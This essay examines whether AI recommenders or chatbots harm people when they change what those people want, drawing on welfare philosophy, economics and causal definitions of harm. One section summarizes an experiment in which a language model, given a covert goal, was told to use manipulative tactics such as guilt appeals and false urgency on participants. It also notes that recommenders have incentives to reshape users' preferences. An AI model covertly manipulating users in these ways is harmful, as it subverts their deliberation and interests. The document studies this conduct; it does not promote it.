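# Judging whether a person is harmed when AI influence changes what they want

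## Welfare, preference and harm: the ideas needed

An influence harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been. This is hard to judge when the influence also changes what she wants, because one standard measure of her welfare is whether she gets what she wants. The problem is older than computing. Economists met it when studying advertising and addiction, and philosophers when studying manipulation. It now arises in a new form with recommender systems, the programs that choose which video or post a user sees next, and with AI assistants that talk with people about what to buy or believe.

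Suppose Anna plays the cello in an amateur quartet and installs a video app. At first she watches a few clips before bed. The recommender shows her more of the kinds of clip that hold her attention. A year later she watches for two hours every evening and has left the quartet, which she does not miss. She says she prefers her evenings as they are, though a year ago she would have called them a waste. Did the app harm her?

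Harm is easier to judge when AI influence leads people to act against what they still want. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes users whom engaging recommendations keep on a platform when they do not want to stay, and argues that small losses, such as laundry left undone, can add up to years of scrolling. Those users can complain that they still want to leave, whereas Anna has no complaint. Her case is plausible, since a recommender may perform better if it changes people. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) notes that such systems can have an incentive to make users' behaviour more predictable, which helps to increase engagement.

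### Three theories of welfare

Welfare, or well-being, is how well a person's life goes for that person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* distinguishes it from moral value. Giving money to a charity may be morally good, but whether it is good for the giver is a separate question. Philosophers usually follow Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) in sorting theories of welfare into three families. *Philosophical Taxonomies of Well-Being* quotes Parfit's definitions and proposes a broader taxonomy.

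According to hedonism, welfare is the balance of pleasure over pain. To judge Anna's year, a hedonist would ask how intense the pleasure of her evenings was and how long it lasted, and compare them with evenings at the cello. The best-known objection is Robert Nozick's experience machine, which would give its user any experiences she liked, such as those of writing a great novel, without her knowing she was on a machine. Many people would refuse to plug in, which suggests they care about more than how life feels from the inside.

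Preference-satisfaction theories hold that a person's welfare consists in getting what she prefers. They can explain what is missing in the experience machine, because someone who wants to write a novel does not get her wish by hallucinating one. Economists had a more practical reason to adopt these theories. Pleasure is hard to measure and harder to compare between people, but economists can observe a person's choices, use them to rank her options, and build a utility function from the ranking. Parfit raises a problem by imagining a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning, with a free and endless supply. If every satisfied desire adds to welfare, addiction to this drug would seem to make a person much better off. One reply gives priority to preferences about one's life as a whole, such as the preference not to be an addict. The Stanford Encyclopedia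 of Philosophy entry raises a deeper objection, taken from Aristotle, that people want things because they think them good, so the wanting cannot be what makes them good.

According to objective list theories, certain goods, such as friendship and knowledge, benefit a person whether or not she wants them. On this view Anna has probably lost something, since she gave up a skill and the company of three other players. Critics call these theories elitist because they imply that things can be good for people who neither enjoy nor want them. Defenders can answer that a view about what is good for Anna does not permit anyone to interfere with her evenings. They can also adopt a hybrid theory, on which the listed goods benefit a person only if she also enjoys or wants them. The hybrid is easier to accept, but where it relies on wanting, whether Anna was harmed again depends partly on her changed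 preferences.

### The comparative account of harm

A theory of welfare measures how well a life goes. To get from there to harm, most philosophers compare two lives. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, gives the formal version: an event is overall harmful for a person if and only if she is better off in the closest possible world where it does not occur than she is as a result of it. A possible world is a complete way things could have gone. In symbols, with W for welfare,

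effect on welfare = W(life with the influence) − W(life without it),

and a negative result is a harm. This concerns harm overall. Unruh, in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, keeps it apart from *pro tanto* harm, which is harm in some respect: a footballer who twists her ankle while scoring may be better off overall, thanks to her bonus pay, and the ankle is still a harm. Losing the quartet could be a pro tanto harm to Anna within a life that has improved.

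*A Causal Analysis of Harm* quotes the philosopher Ben Bradley, who finds that the account faces seemingly fatal counterexamples and that no alternative has gained any acceptance. One difficulty is pre-emption. If Anna had not installed this app, she might have installed a rival's and been just as badly off. The subtraction would then give zero, and the account would imply that the app did her no harm. Omissions cause the opposite problem. If a friend decides to keep a concert ticket he had meant to give Anna, she is worse off than she would have been, so the account implies that he harmed her, though few people would say he did.

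Supporters like the account partly because it seems to work with any theory of welfare. De Villiers-Botha (2018), in *Harm*, argues that it isn't really neutral, and that pre-emption and omission cause problems for it because it cannot accommodate the unstated ideas about well-being that people use when judging harm. Adam Wingårdh, a doctoral student at the London School of Economics, argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases it is neither true that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event nor true that she would not. Anna's missing year is an example, since she might have kept up the cello, or quarrelled with the viola player and taken up running, and perhaps there is no fact about which she would have done.

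Even with a definite answer about the missing year, a preference-satisfaction theorist could not yet compare Anna's two lives. A hedonist can measure the pleasure in each life, and a list theorist can count the goods in each. The preference theorist must first choose whether to rank the lives by Anna's preferences from before the app or from after it. The app partly produced the later preferences, so using them to judge the app's effect could be criticized as circular.

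### Changed beliefs and changed basic preferences

Some changes of preference raise no such puzzle. Strohmaier and Messerli (2023), in *Preference Change*, imagine someone choosing between two lottery tickets. She is indifferent until she learns that the left-hand one is the winner, and then she wants it very much. Her preference for that ticket is *derived*: it rests on a further preference, for winning, together with a belief. A *basic* preference does not rest on a further preference plus a belief, so new facts alone do not explain a change in it. (Strohmaier and Messerli say "fundamental".)

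Decision theory represents beliefs as probabilities and preferences as utilities, so it can distinguish a change in one from a change in the other. In another of their examples, a student is deciding whether to apply to a university. She puts her chance of acceptance at 0.4. Applying and getting in has a utility of 20 for her, applying and failing has −10, and not applying has 0. The expected utility of applying is 0.4 × 20 + 0.6 × (−10) = 2, so she applies. If she hears that the university has become more selective and lowers her estimate to 0.3, the expected utility falls to −1 and she does not apply, though she values each outcome exactly as before. If her estimate instead stays at 0.4 but she comes to care less about university, so that getting in is worth only 10, the expected utility is −2 and again she does not apply. An observer who sees only that she did not apply cannot tell whether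 her beliefs or her preferences changed.

Whether a preference is basic depends on what it rests on, and the cause of a change does not settle that. Strohmaier and Messerli describe an outgoing person who loses his taste for social events after he learns from a letter that someone he loves has died. The information changed a basic preference rather than showing him that parties were a poor means to something else he wanted. Basic preferences can also change as people grow up or, in some of the cases philosophers call adaptive preferences, when their options are limited. A preference can be both kinds at once, as when a citizen values democracy for itself and because she thinks it curbs corruption.

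The distinction between basic preferences and preferences that depend on beliefs matters for judging harm. If Anna left the quartet because a run of clips falsely convinced her that the cello was ruining her hearing, she made a mistake by her own standard. Her basic preferences did not change, so we can use them to compare her life in the quartet with her life outside it. If she instead simply stopped caring about playing well, there is no false belief to correct.

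### Stigler and Becker's stable tastes

The problem would be much smaller if every apparent change in taste were really a change in information or circumstances. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed that economists work on this assumption. They compared tastes to the Rocky Mountains, which will still be there next year and are the same for everyone.

Their model puts a production process between the shop and the consumer's satisfaction. Households get utility from "commodities" such as music appreciation, which they make for themselves:

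U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where each Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs).

The function U stays the same, but the cost of producing each Z, its "shadow price", changes. Listening to good music builds up what Stigler and Becker call consumption capital, in effect a trained ear, so later hours of listening produce more appreciation. The shadow price of appreciation falls and the listener consumes more of it, though his taste for it hasn't changed. With heroin, the commodity is euphoria, and each dose runs down the capital that produces it, so its shadow price rises and the same euphoria takes more heroin next time. If the user's demand for euphoria hardly responds to its price, he uses more heroin while getting less euphoria.

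Advertising was the harder test, because John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that its central function was to create desires. Stigler and Becker answered that advertising supplies knowledge, "real or fancied", about what a product will do. In their simplest version, x units of a product yield Z = g·x units of the commodity, where g rises with advertising, and the shadow price of Z is the product's price divided by g. An advertisement that doubles g therefore halves the shadow price. The buyer's wants stay the same, but she now believes, rightly or wrongly, that the product is a cheaper way to satisfy them.

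Anna fits the scheme quite well. She has always wanted some mixture of relaxation and music. The app made relaxation easier to get, while every evening away from the cello reduced her musical capital and made music harder to enjoy. We can then use one utility function to evaluate both of her lives. Stigler and Becker themselves reason this way when they conclude that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than he would be if somebody kept the drug from him.

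Stigler and Becker said openly that their thesis of stable tastes cannot be proved directly, and asked readers to judge it by how much behaviour it explains. That is a reasonable standard for a theory of demand, but meeting it does not establish that tastes are stable, and Strohmaier and Messerli give good reasons to think that they sometimes change. Heroin acts on the nervous system, where preferences have their physical basis, so it would be surprising if it left every basic preference unchanged. Much the same holds for brain damage, pregnancy and the maturing of a child. The stable-taste model also needs extra assumptions, such as a hidden commodity called euphoria and an inelastic demand for it, and at some point these become more contrived than admitting that a taste has changed. Strohmaier and Messerli also caution against the opposite habit, since anyone can explain any puzzling behaviour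 by positing a new taste, and Stigler and Becker may be right to treat fashion as a contest for social distinction. A model's predictions alone are not enough to judge harm, because two models can fit Anna's viewing history equally well and imply different answers about whether she is worse off.

### Manipulation: damaged interests or damaged control

Whether the app manipulated Anna may depend on the same question, if manipulation is defined in terms of a person's interests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) describes the rival definitions. Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as making someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion in ways that are typically, or probably in the context, not in her self-interest. Applying this definition to Anna requires knowing what her interests are. By contrast, Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation perverts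 how a person reaches decisions, forms preferences or adopts goals. His definition does not require that she end up worse off.

Writers on AI divide in a similar way. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), a study of emotional manipulation by chatbots, describes manipulation as covert influence that bypasses reason and undermines autonomy. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* treats harm as one of four dimensions of manipulation, alongside incentives, intent and covertness.

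A person can suffer one of these two kinds of damage without the other. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Tonya has autonomously decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and Irving manipulates her into staying away. She is better off for it, yet it seems that he should have used an honest method had one been available. Cases like this explain why the entry finds few if any defenders of the view that manipulation is wrong only because it harms its target. They also count against the view that it is wrong only because it undermines autonomy, since Irving was helping Tonya keep to her own decision. Similarly, proof that the app bypassed Anna's judgment would support a serious charge against its makers, but it would not show that her life now goes worse.

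Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind built this division into an experiment in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), where they call the two kinds *process harm* and *outcome harm*. Manipulation always involves process harm, because it tries to subvert the target's own deliberation. It involves outcome harm only if it changes a belief or behaviour in a way that goes against the target's self-interest. The distinction matters in law because, as they note, Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act prohibits subliminal techniques and the exploitation of vulnerabilities only where these cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm.

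Nine studies tested the model Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant first used a scale from 0 to 100 to mark their position on a public policy, their preferred split of money between a safe and a risky fund, or their preference between two invented food supplements. Some then talked with a model that had a covert goal and instructions to use manipulative tactics. Others talked with a model that had the covert goal but was not told to use those tactics and was told not to deceive. A control group turned over flip cards that also leaned to one side. Afterwards, everyone marked their position again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or by giving up part of a bonus for a donation, an investment or a supplement trial.

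To measure process harm, the team counted the share of the model's replies in the policy studies that contained at least one of eight manipulative cues, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. The share was 30.3% when the model was instructed to manipulate and 8.8% when it was not. To measure outcome harm, they counted participants whose position hardened in the direction of the model's goal or crossed the midpoint towards it, and participants who took the actions on offer. They compared the odds of each outcome with the odds in the flip-card group. The model's effects were strongest in finance and weakest in health. The instruction to manipulate more than tripled the share of replies with cues but often made no significant difference to outcomes, and appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change, so the amount of process harm is a poor guide to how much people change.

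The outcome score, however, does not measure whether a change served the participant's interests. The model promoted the safe fund to some participants and the risky fund to others, and any shift toward the promoted fund counted. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this measure, which they label "persuasive efficacy", is a proxy, and explain that deliberately harming participants would be unethical. The control group's cards were also slanted, so the study compares the effects of two partisan sources rather than a person's welfare with and without an influence.

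In the supplement studies, the same shift on the scale from 0 to 100 can reflect either a new belief or a change in what a participant cares about. One of the sleep supplements worked quickly but could leave the user groggy the next morning; the other was slower and carried less risk. A participant who moved towards the fast one may have acquired a new belief about how well it worked. Or she may have come to care less about a clear head in the morning, in which case her earlier and later preferences rank the same two nights differently.

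## The circularity argument

On a preference-satisfaction theory, we compare Anna's two lives by asking which she prefers, and her answer before the app is the opposite of her answer after it. The circularity argument turns this difficulty into an objection to judging harm by preferences at all. It has four premises:

1. An influence harms a person overall if and only if it leaves her worse off than she would have been without it.
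2. Her preferences fix which of the two lives is worse for her.
3. The influence changes her basic preferences, so that her earlier and later preferences rank the two lives in opposite orders.
4. Nothing in the idea of preference satisfaction determines which set of preferences counts.

A preference-satisfaction theory alone therefore cannot settle whether the influence harmed her. This makes the theory incomplete rather than circular. The reasoning becomes circular when someone judges the influence by her later preferences, because the influence helped to produce that standard.

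The argument depends mostly on premise 4. Whether a preference is satisfied depends on both the preference and how things turn out. An evening of videos frustrates Anna's earlier preference and satisfies her later one, and both are equally facts about satisfaction. A theorist may add that only current preferences count, but Anna's current preferences on the day she installs the app differ from her current preferences a year later.

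Most of the standards that philosophers and economists have proposed require rejecting one of these premises. People who judge by Anna's earlier preferences reject premise 4 because the app did not produce those preferences, and people who judge by her later preferences reject it because she has to live with them. The own-time standard, which scores each life by the preferences she would hold in it, also requires rejecting premise 4, as does weighing the two sets of preferences against each other. A more cautious proposal counts an influence as harmful only if it was harmful by both sets. Its supporters accept the argument for cases like Anna's and give no verdict on them.

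Other standards don't require rejecting premise 4. One replaces Anna's actual preferences in premise 2 with idealized ones, those she would have with full information and clear reasoning. This helps only if the app has not changed her idealized preferences too. Hedonists and objective list theorists reject premise 2. *Endogenous preferences, environmental economics, and welfare* (Beck, 2026) also rejects it, treating preferences only as evidence of welfare. If Stigler and Becker were right that tastes are stable, premise 3 would never be true.

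Rejecting premise 1 helps less than one might expect. Suppose we ask whether Anna's life falls below some decent level, rather than comparing it with the life she would otherwise have had. We still need her preferences, or some other standard, to judge whether it does.

### Three verdicts on Anna's year

To make the disagreement exact, suppose that by Anna's earlier preferences an evening with the cello is worth 10 and an evening of videos is worth 4, and that by her later preferences they are worth 3 and 8.

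| | Earlier preferences | Later preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Evenings with the cello | 10 | 3 |
| Evenings with videos | 4 | 8 |

Without the app she would have played the cello and kept her earlier preferences. With it, she watches videos and has the later ones. Subtracting the score of the life without the app from the score of the life with it gives

- by the earlier preferences, 4 − 10 = −6, a harm;
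- by the later preferences, 8 − 3 = +5, a benefit;
- by the own-time standard, 8 − 10 = −2, a smaller harm.

The −2 is less secure than the other two results. The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, as they are on a temperature scale. If we multiply both of the later scores by 1.5, the cello gets 4.5 and videos get 12, but these numbers represent the same preferences. The app is still a benefit by the later preferences, since 12 − 4.5 = +7.5. But the own-time result becomes 12 − 10 = +2, so changing the units has turned a harm into a benefit. Anyone who uses the own-time standard therefore needs a way to compare how strongly Anna wanted things in one year with how strongly she wants them in the next. The earlier and later standards don't require this comparison, because each uses only one column of the table.

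The own-time result can also be split into −6 and +4. The −6 is the loss of the cello, scored by her earlier preferences. The +4 is the rise in the score of a video evening from 4 to 8, though the evening itself is the same. Making Anna keener on videos therefore counts as a gain under the own-time standard. If the app had made her keener still, raising the score to 11, the total would have been positive.

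### Three problems that people call circular

People who call preference-based judgments of harm circular may be referring to any of three problems, and solving one may not solve the others.

The most general problem is that the influence changes the preferences used to judge it. This can happen without anyone benefiting. Suppose the app had made Anna value her evenings less, however she spent them, so that she now rated the cello 3 and videos 2. She would then be worse off by both her earlier and her later preferences, but the standard would still have changed. Parenthood and old age also change it, without anyone having arranged the change.

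*Self-confirming influence* is a narrower problem, in which the influence creates the preferences that lead the person to approve of its result, as in Anna's +5. If we treat her approval as evidence that the app has been good for her, the strength of that evidence depends on how easily she could have disapproved. If the app leaves nearly all its users pleased with whatever it has led them to do, Anna's being pleased is very weak evidence. A preference theorist can reply that her approval isn't evidence of some further fact, since being better off consists in getting what she now prefers. That reply is consistent, but it implies that anyone who can make Anna like an outcome can thereby make that outcome good for her.

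Someone might try to repair the theory by excluding manipulated preferences from welfare. This is strictly circular if they also define manipulation partly by damage to a person's interests, as Anne Barnhill does, because each definition then depends on the other. If the app did not manipulate Anna, her later preferences count and the result is +5. She has lost nothing, so the app did not manipulate her. If the app did manipulate her, only her earlier preferences count and the result is −6. She has lost a good deal, so the app manipulated her. Both assumptions fit the definitions, which give no reason to choose between them. Joseph Raz's definition avoids this circle because it concerns how a person reaches decisions and forms preferences, and does not mention her interests. Anyone who uses it still needs to argue that a preference with a bad history cannot be a guide to what is good for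 someone now.

### Galbraith and Hayek on created wants

Economists argued about self-confirming influence in the context of advertising. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), John Kenneth Galbraith complained that his colleagues took consumers' wants as "given data" and asked only how to satisfy them. They also declined to compare a man's satisfactions before and after he grew rich, arguing that "he is a different man; there is no real standard for comparison". Galbraith thought this defence implausible but conceded that nobody could disprove it, so in the chapter *The Dependence Effect* he made an argument that does not need the comparison.

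Galbraith asks the reader to imagine a man whom demons assail every morning with a passion for silk shirts, chamber pots, or orange squash. However odd the passion, we should applaud an effort to find the goods that quench it. But if the man cultivated the demons himself, and each effort to satisfy them stirs them up further, he might wonder whether he needs "more goods or fewer demons". Galbraith thought that an affluent economy was in this second position, because production creates wants, passively when people see what their neighbours have and actively through advertising. An economist who then defends production because it satisfies those wants resembles a philanthropist who collects money for hospital beds and ignores the town doctor, who is knocking down pedestrians to keep the beds full. Galbraith concludes that we can no longer assume that welfare is higher when production is higher,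 since "it may be the same".

Friedrich Hayek replied in *The 'Non Sequitur' of the 'Dependence Effect'* (1961). He granted that people would not want most of the goods of civilized life if others did not produce them, and he counted only food, shelter and sex as innate wants. But he argued that this does not make the other wants unimportant. His own taste for the novels of Jane Austen or Anthony Trollope was not, he wrote, "original with myself", and nobody wanted literature before there was any. Schools deliberately instil the taste. Galbraith's reasoning, if sound, would prove that literature, music and painting are worth very little.

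Hayek's objection is a good one against Galbraith's claim that wants must be original with the individual to be urgent, which the case of literature makes very hard to believe. It is weaker against Galbraith's formal conclusion, which is only that more production need not mean more welfare. The example also persuades because most readers already think that a taste for Austen is worth having, and they would not say the same of a taste for orange squash. Hayek could not have based that judgment simply on the approval of people who had acquired the taste, since people who drink orange squash approve of their taste too.

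Hayek also conceded that if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers will want, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity". He denied that any producer could, because each competes with many others and their uncoordinated efforts together are only one part of a consumer's surroundings. Even if only one producer were trying to influence a consumer, he expected the example of other people to have more effect. How far this reassures us about Anna is partly an empirical question. A single system picks each of her clips based on how she responded to the last, which is closer to deliberately determining what she wants than a billboard is. And if she sees other people's tastes mostly through the same app, their example counteracts its influence less than Hayek supposed.

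### The as-judged-by-themselves test

Half a century later, the same difficulty came up in public policy. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein recommended that governments and firms steer people by changing how they present a choice, without removing options or making any of them costly. Examples include putting salad first on a cafeteria menu and enrolling staff in a pension plan that they may leave. Thaler and Sunstein required that a nudge make people better off, "as judged by themselves", to keep its designers from imposing their own values. The phrase doesn't specify whether people should judge before or after the nudge.

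Sunstein (2017), in *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves*, found that this ambiguity does not matter in many cases. Luke has heart disease and wants to take his medicine but forgets, and his doctor's text messages help him do what he already wanted. Ted wishes he could stop smoking, and gruesome pictures on the cigarette packet get him to quit. Both men would welcome these nudges beforehand and are glad of them afterwards, so both readings of the test give the same result.

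Sunstein and the economist Robert Sugden disagree about how many cases resemble Ted's. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent said they did. In *'Better off, as judged by themselves'* (2017), Sugden replied that asking about any issue made it very easy to agree, and that the question was itself a nudge because it began by telling respondents that many people believe they have such a problem. He thought it more informative to look at how many people use devices that restrain them, such as the button that lets online gamblers lock themselves out of their accounts. At one British betting firm with 2.7 million users, people locked about 3,000 accounts a week.

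The problem arises when the nudge itself produces the approval. In Sunstein's examples, Mary is enrolled by default in a Bronze health plan, which is cheap and covers less. She prefers Bronze and has no interest in switching. If the default had been Gold, which costs more and covers more, she would have preferred Gold. Thomas, who is seriously ill, follows his doctor's advice to have an operation when the doctor stresses what he stands to lose without it. He would have followed the opposite advice just as readily if the doctor had stressed what he stood to lose by having the operation.

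Mary would end up preferring Bronze to Gold in one world and Gold to Bronze in the other, so the designer cannot use her later preferences to choose the default. Her case is harder than Anna's in one respect, because Anna had an earlier preference but Mary had none before she met the default, so we cannot apply the earlier standard to her. Sunstein accepts that Mary and Thomas will approve of the result whichever way they are nudged, and he thinks some direct inquiry into their welfare is unavoidable here.

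Sunstein still thinks the test rules some things out. In his example, Gretchen likes the high-calorie lunches at her employer's cafeteria until a redesign puts salad and fruit in front of her, and she comes to like those instead. If she had disliked the salad, the nudge would have failed the test. This constraint is real but weak, because it rules out only influences that fail to win people over. Sunstein himself recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

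Another of his cases may not raise the problem, though it looks similar. Jonathan enjoyed talking on his phone while driving until vivid warnings made him stop, and he now can't imagine why anyone would do it. If the warnings taught him how dangerous it was, they changed only his beliefs, and we can judge the nudge by his desire to stay alive, which he had all along. If they instead made phones repellent to him regardless of the risk, his case raises the same problem as Gretchen's.

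Sugden objects to the way Sunstein describes the hard cases. He thinks a nudge changes the context on which people's preferences depend, rather than replacing an earlier preference with a later one. Thomas agrees to the operation while he is thinking in the terms his doctor chose. If he reads a medical website that frames it the opposite way shortly before the operation, he may wish he had refused. Sunstein therefore cannot assume that people will stay content after a nudge. Thomas's judgment of what makes him better off also varies with the context, so we cannot use it to decide which context he should choose in. Sugden thinks Thaler and Sunstein need people to have "latent" preferences, which stay the same in every context, and he doubts that people have any.

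If Sugden is right about Anna too, premise 3 is false of her. She would have a single set of preferences, which favours videos when she is holding her phone and the cello when an old friend from the quartet calls. One could test this by checking whether she still likes video evenings after a fortnight away from the app. But a small change would repair the argument, because the idea of preference satisfaction doesn't determine which context counts either. In any case, a year of daily use, unlike a single default or a doctor's choice of words, may leave her with a taste for videos in every context.

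The philosopher L. A. Paul studies lasting changes of this sort, and calls an experience personally transformative if it changes what a person values. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes a man who prefers to stay child-free for the sake of his friends, his volunteering and the projects he can afford. He knows from talking to parents that if he adopted a child, he would probably come to prefer life as a parent. Suppose the government nudges him into adopting and afterwards asks whether he is glad. He is, so the nudge passes the test, but only because it changed his values. Pettigrew thinks this result is wrong, and proposes instead to weigh the values a person holds at different times.

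In *As Judged by Themselves* (2025), Paul and Sunstein conclude that the test is indeterminate for such life-changing decisions, because people might be happy with their choice either way. The man who became a father is content, but he would also have been content to stay child-free. The same is true of Anna. If she had never installed the app, she would have rated her evenings with the cello at 10 and videos at 4, and would have been glad she had left the app alone. Paul and Sunstein suggest that direct criteria of welfare may settle such cases, but they acknowledge serious questions about whether the goods in two such different lives can be compared at all.

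### Causal definitions of harm

Computer scientists have tried to define harm precisely enough for an automated system to avoid it, and their definitions show exactly where the changing preferences cause trouble. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the comparative account. They describe a situation with a structural causal model, which is a set of equations for how each variable depends on the others. The user's preferences enter as a utility function U, and the harm done by an action is the expected value of

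max{0, U(what would have followed from a default action) − U(what did follow)}.

The default might be no treatment or the standard treatment. Because of the "max", only outcomes worse than the alternative count as harm. A mirror-image formula measures benefit.

The paper's opening example applies the definition to two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. The first cures 60 per cent and does nothing for the rest, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80 per cent survive. The second cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent, so 80 per cent survive again. A system that compares only survival rates cannot tell the treatments apart. But the first kills nobody, while half of the patients killed by the second would have recovered untreated, which is 0.5 × 0.2 = 10 per cent of all who receive it. The expected harm is therefore 0 for the first treatment and 0.1 for the second, which matches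 doctors' preference for the first. The calculation is sound here because the patients want to survive whichever treatment they get.

If the default action is to show Anna nothing, the harm is max{0, 10 − 4} = 6 with her earlier preferences as U. With her later preferences, the harm is max{0, 3 − 8} = 0 and the benefit is 5. The definition works with either function, but it takes the function as an input and provides no way to choose it.

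Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, set out to handle the cases of pre-emption and omission that embarrass the comparative account. Their model contains a utility function on outcomes, with values from 0 to 1, and a default utility, which is roughly the level that the person is entitled to expect. An action harms her if it meets two conditions:

- the outcome has a utility below the default;
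- the action, rather than some alternative, causes this outcome rather than a better one.

For what they call strict harm, they also require that the alternative would not in fact have led to something even worse.

The second condition deals with pre-emption. In an example Beckers and colleagues take from Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, so by the simple comparison the heart attack did not harm him. Beckers and colleagues hold fixed the fact that the cannonball did not kill him and ask what would have happened without the heart attack. He would have lived. By the same reasoning, the makers of Anna's app could not defend themselves by saying that a rival's app would have influenced her anyway. The first condition deals with omissions. A waiter whose customer leaves no tip is harmed in the United States,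 where he can expect one, but not in countries where he can't.

None of this helps when preferences change. We can divide Anna's scores by ten to fit the scale and set the default at 0.7. By her earlier preferences, videos get 0.4, which is below both the default and the 1.0 she would have had from the cello, so the app harmed her. By her later preferences, videos get 0.8 and the cello gets 0.3, so neither condition for harm is met. A higher default would not change that verdict, because the second condition requires a better alternative. Beckers and colleagues acknowledge that a verdict of harm depends very much on the choice of utility function and default, and they write that whoever makes the charge must justify both. They usually use the person's own utility function, but they would allow the parent's when judging whether a parent harms a child by refusing ice cream.

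The model can include Anna's preferences in the outcome, so that it compares "videos, with the later preferences" and "cello, with the earlier preferences". The modeller then has to choose a single function to score these pairs, which raises the original problem again. Scores of 8 for videos and 10 for cello reproduce the own-time standard and give a harm of 2. Scores of 4 and 10 give a harm of 6, and scores of 8 and 3 give no harm.

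Richens and colleagues note in an appendix that an action may change the user's preferences as well as the outcome. They point to *path-specific objectives*, which count an action's direct effect on the user's feedback but exclude any effect that comes from changing her preferences. A recommender with such an objective would get no credit for making Anna fonder of videos, so it would have less incentive to do so. But the objective does not measure harm, as Richens and colleagues point out. If Anna's tastes shifted anyway as a side effect, somebody would still have to choose between −6 and +5.

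## Sour grapes and adaptive preferences

Nobody took Anna's cello away. She could have gone back to the quartet at any point in the year, and she stopped wanting to because something else held her attention. Philosophers have written much more about people who stop wanting a thing because they cannot have it. Their standard example is Aesop's fox, who jumps for some grapes, fails to reach them, and walks off declaring that they are sour. The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster (1983), in *Sour Grapes*, called such preferences *adaptive*: the limits on what a person can get shape what she wants, through a process she does not notice. (The economist Carl Christian von Weizsäcker uses the word differently, for a preference that leans towards whatever one already has.)

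Elster criticized the kind of utilitarianism that measures welfare by satisfied wants. In the chapter *Sour grapes*, he asks why anyone should judge a choice by people's wants when those wants "may be shaped by a process that preempts the choice". If an official is handing out grapes, leaving out the fox does not reduce welfare on this measure, since the fox thinks they are sour. But he thinks so only because he was sure he would be left out, so the expectation of being excluded produced the preference that seems to justify excluding him, though nobody planned this.

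In his preface to the 2016 edition of *Sour Grapes*, Richard Holton finds two objections in Elster's argument. The first is that if preferences adapted without limit, people would be satisfied whatever the official did, so telling him to satisfy them would give him no guidance. Mary's health plan is a small example, since she would have come to like whichever plan was the default. The second is that the fox would have been better off with the grapes, however well he copes without them. This objection bears directly on harm, but it rests on an intuition that a Stoic who thinks wanting less is as good as having more will not share.

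The fable is also a worse example than its fame suggests. As Holton notes, the fox is wrong that the grapes are sour. If he still likes sweet fruit, his basic preference has survived, and we can use it to judge that he has lost something. The hard case is a fox who knows the grapes are sweet but no longer cares for sweet grapes. Enoch (2020), in *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I*, still counts the mistaken fox's preference as adaptive, because the fox's belief isn't based on evidence. Being unable to reach the grapes is at most a reason to hope they are sour. For judging harm, though, the mistaken fox is like the Anna who wrongly believed that the cello was ruining her hearing.

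### Changes that resemble adaptation

Elster contrasts sour grapes with *character planning*, in which a person knows that her options are limited and deliberately trains herself to want what she can get. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, gives the example of someone with a huge and constant appetite who tries to acquire a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. Elster did not object to character planning, though he thought there was "hubris" in supposing that people can be masters of their own souls. Character planning can fit a person's wants exactly to her possibilities, and it usually works by raising her opinion of what she can have. The fox instead lowers his opinion of what he can't have, and people who do this often adjust their wants more than they need to.

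Learning from experience also differs from sour grapes. Suppose someone has lived in a village for ten years and a city for ten, and now prefers the city. Her preference is based on what the two places were like, so the offer of a cheap cottage in the village would not change her mind. The fox, by contrast, might well want the grapes again if the branch dropped within his reach.

Resignation is the easiest of these to mistake for adaptation, because the person's behaviour can look the same. Enoch describes a teenager who would most like to be a composer, then a philosopher, then a lawyer. She learns that she has too little talent for music, so she studies philosophy. She still ranks the three careers as she did before, and her preference becomes adaptive only if she comes to prefer philosophy even to the career in music she would have had with more talent. Likewise, a fox who gives up on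 the grapes but still thinks they looked delicious has changed only his plans. It therefore helps to ask which alternatives a person prefers her present life to, including those she can't have.

Risks and burdens complicate this further. If the fox could reach the grapes by climbing a dangerous wall, and decides against it, he has only learned how dangerous it is to get them. Enoch therefore reserves the term for preferences that result when information about what is feasible changes how a person ranks the same options, without making any of them more burdensome or less attractive. He concedes that clear examples are harder to find than philosophers had assumed.

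### The contented deprived person

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use adaptation to argue against measuring welfare by preferences. Ingrid Robeyns describes their arguments in LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences*. Sen observed that a sense of what is possible affects "what we dare to desire and what we are pained not to get". Someone who is hungry, ill and without shelter may score well on happiness or desire satisfaction if she has learned to want little and enjoy small mercies. Sen thinks it absurd to conclude that her life is going well. Nussbaum makes a similar point about people who do not want the things on her list of central human capabilities because injustice, ignorance or unreflective habit has deformed their preferences. Both conclude that we should measure welfare by what people are able to do and be.

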